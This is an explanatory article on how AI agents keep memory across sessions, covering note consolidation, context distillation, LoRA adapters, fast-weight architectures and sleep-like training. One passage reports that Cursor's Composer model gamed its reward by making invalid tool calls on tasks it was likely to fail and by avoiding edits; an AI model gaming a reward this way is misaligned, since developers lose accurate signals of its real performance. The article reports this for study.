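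OpenAI has used a background process of this kind in ChatGPT since April 2025, and it released an improved version in 2026. After a trip, for example, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores, which rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time.

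In these products, a general model reorganises the notes. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, trained a model specifically for the job. After each session, a language model writes notes about that session alone. Every eight or ten sessions in the two main tests, the trained model, called the consolidator, takes the new notes together with any older ones the agent has used in the meantime. It can search the memory and reread the sessions that the notes came from. Then it writes a fresh set to replace them all:

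B* = (B \ R) ∪ S

B is the whole memory, R is the set of notes under review, S is the set that replaces them, and B* is the new memory. Anything the consolidator doesn't write again is no longer used, so forgetting is the default.

The researchers trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. For each batch of notes, it produced several alternative replacement sets. An agent with frozen weights then attempted a series of tasks using one set at a time, and each set earned the reward

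r = U(S) + α [U(S) − U(S′)]

Here U is the agent's average performance, S′ is the same set with some notes removed at random, and α sets the weight of the second term. The reward favors useful notes and penalizes harmful ones without anyone having to label them, because removing a useful note lowers performance and removing a harmful one raises it. Removing a duplicate doesn't change performance.

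The researchers trained the consolidator only on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments. They also tested it on ALFWorld, which consists of text-based household tasks, and WebArena, where agents use websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Best rival system | 34.1 | 58.4 | 52.0 |
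| Auto-Dreamer before training | 31.4 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
| Auto-Dreamer after training | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 |

Auto-Dreamer shows a clear gain on ScienceWorld, where its notes took up about 6,900 tokens, compared with 80,900 for the best rival. On ALFWorld, training added only one point over the untrained version. Auto-Dreamer's lead on WebArena is negligible, and one of the two rivals that scored 52.0% had a slightly smaller memory.

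One task shows how rewriting notes helps. The agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. Its original notes named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived, and a mistaken entry about elephants led it to repeat failed commands. The consolidator replaced these entries with advice to compare the available animals, and the agent used that advice to finish in three steps.

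Replacing details with general advice can also hurt performance. In another task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The untrained consolidator kept more details about where things were, while the trained one replaced them with general advice on examining objects. With the trained consolidator's notes, the agent kept searching the wrong desk. If a developer uses dreaming for coding notes, it would help to list specific facts, such as the name of a project's database, as content to preserve, which Anthropic's version allows.

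Reorganising notes too often can also make them less useful. *Useful memories become faulty* describes a test in which GPT-5.4 had to rewrite its notes at every step and merged lessons from unrelated kinds of puzzle. Auto-Dreamer did worse on ScienceWorld when it ran after every session, probably because one session provides too little evidence to generalise from.

### Reading, copying and deleting

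Because notes are text, people can read and correct them. Anthropic's memory stores also keep every earlier version, so a developer can find when an error first appeared and restore the text from before it. Islam and colleagues tested how well notes work after a change of model. Halfway through a test, they replaced the model that extracted and looked up facts with a larger one. The store needed no conversion, and accuracy in the second half was 95.4%, compared with 92.0% with the smaller model throughout.

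Deleting a note may not delete the fact it records, since copies can exist in several places. OpenAI tells users who want ChatGPT to forget something to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, and to remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. In the LEDGER tests, some requests to forget a fact described it without pointing to the message it came from. After these requests, Mem0, a widely used memory system, kept the fact in the set-up tested, and the model repeated it to the user in 17 answers.

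An agent can also fail to use a correct note after the software has found it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents cases where the agent had the current fact in its context but still acted on an older version. Notes about methods are harder to judge than notes about facts because they often omit the evidence behind the method. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory research, warns that an agent may store a workflow as a general skill even though the workflow succeeded only through a shortcut that happened to work in one test.

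A note's usefulness also depends on what the model already knows. "This project uses MySQL" changes hundreds of later queries because the weights already contain MySQL's syntax. If the team had instead moved to a database it built last month, a note that only named the database would give the model almost no useful information. The notes would have to include the manual, just as Gemini needed the Kalamang grammar in its context.

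## How can a session be trained into the weights?

An assistant that relies on a manual has to process it again in every session. A developer could instead train the model on the manual overnight, so that the next day the assistant writes correct queries with only the request in its context. The simplest method is to have the model predict the manual's text token by token, which is how it originally learned about PostgreSQL. But the original training text described PostgreSQL in thousands of different ways, and a manual may state each fact only once. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that had seen a fact in a single wording memorised the sentence but couldn't answer simple questions about it, while models that had seen many paraphrases could.

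### Learning from a copy that has the context

Context distillation trains a model to respond as it would with a given text in its context, even when that text is absent. The developer runs two copies of the model. The teacher receives the text and a question, and the student receives only the question. Training changes the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay frozen.

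Suppose the question is "Which database does this project use?" and only three tokens are possible. With Monday's session in its context, the teacher gives "PostgreSQL" a probability of 90%, "MySQL" 5% and "SQLite" 5%. The student has no information about the project and gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

loss = Σᵥ T(v | C, q, y) ln [T(v | C, q, y) / S(v | q, y)]

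T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. C is the context, q is the question, and y is the part of the answer written so far. In the example, the loss is 0.90 ln 3 + 0.05 ln 0.125 + 0.05 ln 0.167, or about 0.80. It falls to zero when the two copies give every token the same probability. Training averages this loss over every token of many answers to many questions.

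Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their Cartridges in much the same way, but they updated a cache and left the weights frozen. After context distillation, the student needs no cache or document. But it can only learn what the teacher can do. If the teacher writes bad queries even with the manual in its context, the student will learn to write them too.

The training happens in a separate run after the session, whereas some newer networks update part of their own memory while they read.

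### A small set of added weights

Training all of a model's weights takes a lot of memory and produces another full-sized model to store. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W. A condenses the 4,096 numbers that represent a token into 16, and B turns those 16 into a correction to the layer's output. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it.

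The low rank limits what an adapter can do, because the correction can only vary in 16 independent directions. After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA to W permanently. Adding BA to W leaves the model's size and speed unchanged.

### Ten conversations, trained overnight

Dennis and colleagues used LoRA to compare overnight training with repeated compaction. They had Claude Sonnet 4 generate ten conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens between a developer and a coding assistant, each about a different project, such as a game or a security scanner. From these they drew 1,146 test questions: 184 about the user's preferences, 154 about lessons from mistakes and 808 about project facts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with about 7 billion weights, answered the questions.

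For the compaction test, they replaced each conversation with a summary one sixth as long and added about 60,000 tokens of new simulated work on the same project. They did this three times. After each round, the model had the latest summary and the newest work in its context and answered questions about the original conversation.

For the training test, Claude Sonnet 4 extracted facts from the original conversation and the three later ones in three separate passes. This gave about 920 facts per project, many of them near-duplicates. For each fact, Claude wrote 20 short exchanges of the kind the user might have later. For example, if the project limited requests through a particular Redis server, the user might ask "Where do we do rate limiting?" and the assistant would give the address and the limit. The researchers then trained a rank-16 adapter on the roughly 18,000 exchanges for eight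 epochs. The adapted model received only the test question.

This resembles context distillation, with Claude as the teacher, but the student learned from Claude's written answers rather than its probabilities. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Questions about | No context | Three compactions | Overnight training | Full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
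| Preferences | 31.8 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Lessons from mistakes | 9.1 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 93.0 |
| Project facts | 7.7 | 31.5 | 78.2 | 89.3 |
| All | 11.8 | 36.8 | 80.4 | 90.1 |

Most of the damage from compaction came in the first round, when the overall score fell from 90.1% to 43.2%. Training did better than compaction in all ten projects, with scores between 73.8% and 87.3%. Training took about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, or 8.2 hours on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. The researchers put the total cost at about $5 per user per night on rented hardware.

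The experiment did not compare training with stored notes, although the first step of its method produces a list of notes that software could have searched for each question. At about 40 tokens per fact, the whole list would have been about 37,000 tokens long, shorter than the conversation the model read for the last column. The experiment therefore shows that training beats repeated summaries, but not whether it beats a good memory store.

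Dennis and colleagues also didn't test whether the adapted model had become worse at anything else, such as general knowledge or coding, and they note that nobody has measured the effect on refusals and other safety behaviour. They chose eight passes through the data because that number gave the best results on the test questions themselves, which slightly inflates the result. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, the practice exchanges and the test questions, then graded the answers. The questions mostly test recall, in the same short format as the practice exchanges.

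### How much the model gained, and what it lost

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measure gains and losses separately. The consolidation rate is the share of the context's benefit that remains once the context is gone:

consolidation rate = (score after training − score before) / (score with context − score before)

This rate is (80.4 − 11.8) / (90.1 − 11.8), or about 0.88, in Dennis and colleagues' experiment. Compaction scores 0.32 on the same scale. The rate can exceed 1, as it does for preferences, where the trained model did better than the model with the full conversation.

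The retention rate covers everything the update was supposed to leave alone:

retention rate = score after training on other tasks / score before on other tasks

Nobody can calculate this for Dennis and colleagues' adapters, because they ran no other tasks.

Cortex, developed by Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Zhejiang University, is a form of context distillation. Given a guide to a new software package, for example, the model writes questions a user might ask and answers them with the guide in its context. A student then trains on those answers without the guide. It learns to match the probabilities of the teacher, which has the guide, and the vectors the teacher computes for each token at every layer. For agent tasks, the questions come from the training environment instead, and only successful attempts are used.

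Cortex changes only the feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately after attention has combined information from different tokens. Earlier research suggests that these networks hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tried two kinds of update. A synaptic update adds LoRA matrices to the existing weights, while a structural update adds a few new units and leaves the existing weights alone. Both can become a permanent part of the model.

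The method can partly solve the problem of the brand-new database. The researchers took short guides to 15 Python packages released between November 2025 and February 2026 and wrote 150 programming tasks that used the packages. After training on all 15 guides together, a Qwen2.5 model recovered 66% to 74% of the benefit of having the guides in context, with a retention rate of 98% to 99%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recovered over 90% when it learned one guide at a time, but only 45% to 59% when it learned all 15 together.

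On the same kind of task, a larger OpenAI model recovered 16.6 percentage points more when a LoRA adapter learned from the teacher's probabilities than when it learned only from the written answers. When the context contained instructions about behaviour, Cortex preserved 95% to 100% of their effect. One of the two instructions told the model to seek power.

An update can have a high consolidation rate and still damage the model's other abilities. When GPT-OSS-20B trained on advice for household tasks in a text-based simulation, the synaptic update had a higher consolidation rate than the structural update (101% compared with 97%). But on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the synaptic update had a retention rate of 23%, compared with 95% for the structural update. On customer-service tasks, the synaptic update lowered the same model's completion rate from 60.3%, measured before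 training and without advice, to 56.3%.

### Fifty facts in a row

A persistent agent would need many updates, so Zhang and colleagues also taught a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model 50 new facts one after another. After the last update, the structural version had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%, compared with 80.6% and 97.2% for the synaptic version. The best older fact-editing method had a consolidation rate of 28.5%. Four of the older methods damaged the model so badly that at least 86% of its answers became repetitive or ran to the length limit.

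Each structural update added only 740,000 numbers, so all 50 together enlarged the model by about 0.3%.

The model was much better at repeating the new facts than at using them. Both versions answered about 95% of direct questions correctly. On questions that required an inference from the new fact, the structural version scored 49.4% and the synaptic version 30.7%. An assistant trained on the switch from PostgreSQL to MySQL might therefore name MySQL when asked which database is in use, but still recommend pg_dump, a PostgreSQL tool, for the next backup.

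During each update, Zhang and colleagues froze the adapters from earlier updates. This kept the numbers that encode earlier facts from being overwritten, but all the adapters are active on every input, so a new one changes the vectors that reach the old ones and can spoil their effect. To limit this damage, they used replay, in which the model also practised the questions from earlier updates, with answers it had generated just before the new training began. With replay, the model still answered more than 96% of questions about a fact correctly after 25 further updates. Without it, the structural version answered 40.5% correctly and the synaptic version 8.0%.

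### Letting the model choose where to update

If a developer doesn't want to replay old material, another possibility is to confine each update to a part of the network where it does little harm. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a model to choose that part itself. For each new passage of text, the model writes ten alternative lists of layers, each naming up to ten of its 28 layers. The software makes a copy of the model for each list, trains adapters on the listed layers and scores the result:

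reward = accuracy on the new passage − average loss of accuracy on earlier passages

It keeps the best copy and moves on to the next passage. After 50 passages, the researchers return to the original model, train it to prefer the kinds of list that scored well, and repeat the cycle.

The finished model, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was tested on questions about 100 short passages that it learned one after another. This time it chose which layers to update only once per passage, without replay. It answered 35.4% of the questions about a passage correctly immediately after learning it, and 20.46% after learning all 100. A standard method that updates the model passage by passage without choosing layers ended at 1.30%.

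The untouched model, which had never seen the passages, scored 28.17%, so after 100 updates the self-updating model answered fewer questions about them correctly than it would have with no training. Its learned choice of layers did little for retention, since always updating the last ten layers gave 20.10%. The learned choice helped more with new material, where the fixed rule scored 28.78%. The penalty for forgetting had a clearer effect on retention, which was 14.64% without it.

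Results were better on long documents that the model learned in pieces of 2,048 tokens. On documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, the self-updating model scored 37.0%, compared with 35.5% for the original model with the whole document in its context. But there were only 20 documents, so the 1.5-point lead means little. Training on each whole document at once gave a score of 41.5%.

These sequences are short compared with a working life. Dennis and colleagues' method extracted about 230 facts from each conversation, or roughly 100 without near-duplicates, so a single day's work may contain twice as many facts as the whole Cortex sequence.

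Dennis and colleagues avoided the problem by training a fresh adapter on all the conversations so far each time they added one. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82%, but this doesn't show whether a single adapter would stay accurate through successive updates. Retraining also takes longer as conversations accumulate. Four conversations took 8.2 hours on the home graphics card. If the time grows in proportion, a year of 250 such conversations would take more than 500 hours.

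### Training on production use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on its users' work. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights by reinforcement learning. It then tests the new version to check that it has not become worse, and releases it. Cursor could repeat this process to release an improved version "as often as every five hours".

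Speed matters because the training works best on interactions with the same version of the model that the company is training. Older interactions show how users responded to an earlier version.

The gains were modest. In a comparison on live users, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The five-hour figure describes Composer in the spring of 2026 and may not apply to Cursor's current models. Daily Dose of DS, a data-science site, dates the announcement to March 2026. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build at the end of November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor trained its newer models jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, and says that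 the training of one of them, Grok 4.5, included trillions of tokens of data from its product. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives no interval for updates from live use.

This training can teach the assistant habits that help most users, such as checking the configuration file before it writes a query. It would not have taught the assistant that Monday's project uses PostgreSQL, because all users share one set of weights and a fact about one project is false for many others. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations, which could learn more specific things.

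Reinforcement learning has one advantage over context distillation. It doesn't need a teacher that can already do the task, because it can reward any attempt that turns out well.

### Choosing what to learn from

A reward based on users' behaviour can lead a model to learn something its developer didn't intend. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the number of edits was falling.

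Both faults were visible because they affected a figure somebody was watching. Mistakes can be harder to see when the training material is facts from a conversation. One of the lessons that Dennis and colleagues print as an example is that hmac.new() does not exist in Python's standard library. The function does exist, and programmers have used it for more than twenty years. Their method turned this false lesson into practice exchanges, and their test would mark the false answer as correct because it checks only whether the model reproduces what the conversation contained.

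Knowing when to stop training is also hard. Developers commonly use the average loss on test questions to decide. Dennis and colleagues found that this loss was lowest after three passes through the data and then rose, normally a sign that the model has started to memorise the training data and that training should stop. But the share of correct answers kept improving until the eighth pass. The average was misleading because a few tokens dominated it. The model gave these tokens almost no probability, often where it would have worded a correct answer differently. The median loss followed accuracy almost exactly.

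### Undoing an update

On Wednesday the team moves to MySQL, but the adapter from Monday night still biases the assistant towards PostgreSQL. A note in the context might override this bias. The developer can remove the outdated fact by discarding Monday's adapter, but that also removes everything else the assistant learned on Monday.

It gets harder once there have been later updates. If θ stands for the original weights and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ for three nights of training, the model is now

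θ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

The developer can subtract Δ₁ exactly. But the second and third nights' training adjusted a model that contained Δ₁, so θ + Δ₂ + Δ₃ is a new combination that nobody has tested. A cleaner solution is to return to θ and retrain on everything except the bad material. This works only if someone has kept all the old sessions and knows which ones caused the trouble.

At Cursor's pace of updates, a fault that takes two days to discover could have nine more updates built on it by then. Jackson and colleagues describe checks before a release, but no way to remove a single lesson from a model afterwards.

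Another approach is to train the model not to use what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training into the model an instruction to refuse questions about certain subjects. With GPT-OSS-20B, the consolidation rate was 97% to 100%, but the retention rate was only 76% to 83%, mainly because the model also got worse at questions about neighbouring subjects. They add that a model that no longer gives an answer may still have the knowledge in its weights.

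### Separate weights for every user

A chip that runs a language model spends much of its time reading the weights from memory. If many users share the same weights, the chip can read them once and compute the next token for everyone. Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 sequences at once. Serving a single user from a private copy of all the weights might take a hundred times as much computing power per token, or more. A big company whose staff and agents generate thousands of sequences at once could afford its own copy. These figures are a commentator's rough estimates, but the reasoning behind them is sound.

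Adapters avoid most of this cost. For an input x, the adapted layer computes

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The server can compute Wx for all users together and then add each user's small correction. Going by the published dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, one of Dennis and colleagues' adapters has about 10 million numbers and takes up 20 MB, compared with 15 GB for the whole model. Adapters for a million users would take up about 20 TB, while a million full copies would take up 15,000 TB. This saving depends on keeping the adapters separate, because if the developer permanently adds a user's adapter to the weights, that user needs a private copy of the whole model.

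At $5 a night, training would also cost $1,250 a year for a programmer who works 250 days. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the same $5 pays for about 375 requests that each include a 60,000-token conversation from the cache, and Fable is far more capable than the model Dennis and colleagues trained. An agent that makes thousands of requests a day might still save money by training, if the lessons stay valid for long enough.

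A company can avoid the cost of keeping separate weights for each user by training one shared model on everyone's sessions, as Cursor did. It then has to combine updates from many users without mixing up their facts or exposing their secrets.

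## Can a model update its own memory as it reads?

All the training described so far happens after a session. Some researchers instead let part of the network change while the model reads. When the programmer types "This project uses PostgreSQL", some numbers inside the model would change immediately and influence every later reply, without a written note or a separate training run.

Researchers call the numbers that change "fast weights" and the ones that stay fixed "slow weights". The idea goes back at least to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with this kind of writable memory. The running total S in linear attention is a simple example of fast weights, but linear attention adds each new key and value to S regardless of what S already holds.

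### Learning from prediction errors

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, described a more selective memory. Their design, which Google Research first published in December 2024, replaces the running total with a small neural network, M. The slow weights compute a key k and a value v for each token, as in attention. M then takes the key and predicts the value, and the software measures the squared error:

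ℓ(M; k, v) = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Next, the software adjusts M's weights slightly to reduce this error, as in ordinary training, but while the model is in use. The further off M's prediction is, the more its weights change. To read from the memory, the model gives M a query and takes the output, without changing M.

The smallest possible memory is a single number, m, which predicts the value m × k for a key k. Suppose m starts at 0, the key k is 1, the correct value v is 2 and the step size is 0.25. The gradient of the squared error is 2k(mk − v), which is −4 here, so m moves to 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −2 and m moves to 1.5. The error halves each time, so a third appearance would bring m to 1.75.

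Now suppose m is 1.5 and the text pairs the same key with the value 0. The gradient is 3, and m falls to 0.75. If the old value was PostgreSQL and the new one is MySQL, m has moved in the right direction, but after one mention it is still between the two. If both values are correct, because two projects use different databases, each mention of one project damages what the memory holds about the other.

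A larger memory can keep associations from interfering with each other. If M is a matrix, an update for one key changes the output for another key in proportion to the dot product of the two keys, so perpendicular keys don't interfere. But at most 128 vectors of 128 numbers can all be perpendicular to one another, and a long conversation can contain more facts than that. Behrouz and colleagues therefore prefer a network with two or more layers, which can store more complicated relationships. When they replaced it with a matrix, accuracy on a long-context test fell from 92.7% to 85.3%.

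The full Titans update also has momentum and decay:

uₜ = ηₜ uₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; kₜ, vₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here uₜ is the change made at token t, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error and θₜ is the step size. The momentum term ηₜ sets how much of the previous change carries over. Momentum helps when an unexpected statement comes before the useful details. An error message may produce a large prediction error, while the next sentence, which gives the cause, produces a small one. With η close to 1, the memory keeps changing through that second sentence. The decay term αₜ sets how much of the old memory fades, from none at 0 to all at 1. The slow weights compute η, θ and α for each token, so training before release determines when the memory keeps or discards information.

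### What Titans could and couldn't do

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. Attention handled the current stretch of text, and the memory supplied information from earlier stretches. In one test, the best version found an item hidden in 16,000 tokens 95.2% of the time, while three earlier designs with fixed-size memories scored zero. On BABILong, a benchmark that scatters related facts through very long documents, a small Titans model outperformed GPT-4 and kept working beyond two million tokens. However, the researchers had trained Titans on the benchmark's tasks, an advantage GPT-4 did not have.

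Google had not released the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri built a small version from its description in *Titans Revisited* (2025). The memory clearly helped. It raised the model's ranking score from 0.34 to 0.43 on a test of predicting which film a person would watch next, though an older model designed for recommendations scored 0.45.

Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could learn by itself, by freezing the rest of the network and updating only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more training it slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen slow weights kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. The result suggests that such a memory can carry information through a text more easily than it can improve the model. It doesn't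 refute Google's long-context results, because the models tested were small and read at most 512 tokens at a time.

Titans also resets its memory, M, for each new text, returning it to the starting weights it got in training. The programmer's assistant would therefore begin Tuesday with nothing about PostgreSQL in M, unless the software had saved Monday's copy.

### Parts that change at different speeds

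*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary transformer as a system with only two update speeds. The keys and values in its context change with every token, and its feed-forward weights never change after training. The paper proposes adding speeds in between.

In their design, a chain of feed-forward networks replaces the single one in each layer. The first might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Each network adds up the gradients over its own interval and applies them all at once:

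θ ← θ − Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θ; xₜ), summed over the last C tokens

C is the length of the interval, xₜ is the input at token t, and ηₜ is now the step size. Networks with longer intervals take in new information more slowly but keep it for longer, so they may still hold something useful that a faster network has overwritten.

Hope, the model Behrouz and colleagues built on this principle, combines such a chain with a modified Titans memory. In Titans, the weights that produce the keys, values, step size and decay stay fixed during use. In Hope these change too, and only the weights that produce the queries stay fixed. So the text a Hope model reads affects both what it stores and how it stores later text. A developer can also convert an existing transformer by starting the chain from its feed-forward weights.

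The publication Transformer reported that Hope beat standard transformers on several benchmarks and that many people in AI hailed it as a breakthrough. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, disagreed, telling Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

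Liu objects partly because people still prepare the training data and hand it to Hope in neat portions. To learn as a person does, a system would have to gather its own data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add the result to what it knows without overwriting anything. Google's tests measured forgetting, but not whether Hope could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Liu also expects systems with several learning parts to be hard to control, because it is unclear which part caused a mistake.

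Behrouz was also cautious. When an investor asked how far the work had come towards continual learning, he replied that it might be enough, "but I doubt that". One reason for doubt is that, in this design, two networks can update at the same time and both lose the same information. If one updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, this can happen at every ten-thousandth token.

### Consolidation and dreaming

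In *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues try to fix this weakness. They write that Hope's updates only "postpone" forgetting, because the new knowledge has to fit into the same limited capacity as the old. So they give the model regular periods, each with two phases, in which it takes in no new data and works on what it already has.

The first phase, consolidation, moves knowledge from a fast network to a slower one just before the fast network changes. Suppose the next update would overwrite what the fast network holds about Monday's invoices. The software computes the update but doesn't apply it yet. It adds a small set of new weights, much like a LoRA adapter, to the slower network, and then compares two versions of the model. The teacher is the current model, which still has Monday's information. The student has the updated fast network and the new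 weights. The software trains only the new weights until the student responds as the teacher does, and then applies the update.

This is close to context distillation, except that the teacher's advantage is an older state of its own weights instead of a text in its context. The training material comes from the model itself. Training also rewards the student for completing passages the way the teacher did, because the researchers found that the student could hold the knowledge and still use it poorly. The older weights in the slower network stay frozen, so new knowledge doesn't overwrite them, but the network needs more capacity after each sleep. In practice, the developer sets aside a limited number of spare weights in advance and switches them on as needed.

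In the second phase, which the researchers call dreaming, the model writes practice texts about a task to improve itself. As it writes, the software mixes in a randomly chosen part of the network to produce less predictable combinations. The software keeps the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on the task, the text it was trained on gets a reward of 1; otherwise it gets 0. The model then learns to write more texts like the successful ones. Nobody has to write the practice texts, but the method needs a task with a score. For a programmer's preferences about code, for example, somebody would first have to devise a scored task.

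This phase builds on SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model also writes its own training material. The researchers compared the two by having models answer questions about short passages without seeing the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after a model had learned one passage, or 200 passages together.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
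| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| Sleep with both phases | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the self-written practice material, which SEAL already had. The full method adds two to three points. The 200 passages went into a single training run, so the result doesn't show what would happen over 200 separate nights.

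A second comparison used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a model with about a billion weights. Sleep succeeded in 80% of attempts and SEAL in 72.5%. Each method had five attempts at each of eight test puzzles, so the difference was three attempts out of 40. The researchers had selected the puzzles to be solvable.

Consolidation alone did well in a test closer to the original problem, in which the model had to learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context lost most of its gains, while a Hope model with three stages of consolidation came close to the scores it had reached when it learned each language separately. On a 2024 mathematics competition, consolidation also raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for a rival self-training method.

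On BABILong, Hope's accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to ten million tokens, while Titans' accuracy dropped sharply beyond about one million. But Behrouz and colleagues report that all the small models they tested, including Hope, did much worse without training on the benchmark's tasks. A persistent agent can't count on being trained on the exact kind of question it will face.

### An adapter in a single pass

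Titans, Hope and the sleep method all compute gradients after release. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (Suri and Manocha, 2026) describes CLAM, a system that avoids this by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network.

After each session, the base model, whose own weights stay frozen, processes the conversation once. The hypernetwork takes the vectors from every layer and condenses them into a workspace of fixed size. It then blends this with the workspace from earlier sessions:

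Qₜ = normalise[(1 − gₜ) Qₜ₋₁ + gₜ xₜ]

Q is the workspace, xₜ is the material from session t, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Each slot of the workspace has its own gate, so one slot can keep an old fact while another takes in a new one. Finally, the hypernetwork turns the workspace into a LoRA adapter, which stays at about 7 MB regardless of the number of sessions.

The compute-heavy training happens earlier, once for each base model. Suri and Manocha generated about 900,000 training examples from simulated conversation histories of fictional people. They trained the hypernetwork until the base model, with its adapter but without the history, gave the same answers as a larger model with the whole history in its context.

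They tested CLAM with three base models of 2, 4 and 7 billion weights. The two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, test recall of past conversations. Mem0, which stores extracted facts as text, was the strongest competing method overall. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| System | LoCoMo: 2B | 4B | 7B | LongMemEval-S: 2B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.3 | 39.3 | 43.4 | 53.2 |
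| Adapter only | 21.9 | 22.0 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 15.6 |
| Text store only | 40.6 | 40.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 46.8 |
| Mem0 | 41.8 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 25.6 | 49.7 | 32.9 |

CLAM clearly beat Mem0 with the smallest and largest models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 1.2 points ahead on one benchmark and 6.4 points behind on the other, and either gap could be due to chance. But CLAM is much faster. With that model, it built its memory of a LoCoMo conversation in 10.3 seconds, while Mem0 took 201 seconds and the other text-based systems took between 35 and 1,555 seconds.

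The adapter alone does poorly because a workspace of fixed size can't hold every date, name and figure from a long history. CLAM also keeps the original conversations in a searchable store and adds the five best-matching pieces to the context with each question. The adapter helps most when this search fails. It added 12 to 15 points on the 36% of LoCoMo questions where the search missed the relevant passage. In the invoicing project, the adapter might retain roughly how the programmer likes queries written, while the store would supply the server's name.

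The evidence that the adapter accumulates knowledge over many sessions is weaker. When Suri and Manocha discarded the workspace after every session, the adapter's score fell by about five points with the two smaller models. With the largest, it was 24.1% when the workspace was discarded and 23.8% when it was kept. On LongMemEval-S, the adapter's contribution on top of the store was also too small to rule out chance with the two smaller models, and it was borderline with the largest.

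CLAM also doesn't solve the problem of facts that change. On the 29 LongMemEval-S questions about updated facts, the smallest model got three fewer right with the adapter than without it, the middle model got two fewer, and the largest got two more. An outdated adapter may work against an up-to-date store.

### From small models to leading ones

The largest models in these experiments have about 8 billion weights. Transformer cites an estimate of a trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, more than a hundred times as many. The first versions of Hope had 760 million to 1.3 billion, and Chris Paxton, a roboticist, judged Hope "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". The later tests with 8 billion weights weaken that objection a little, but they are still benchmark tests.

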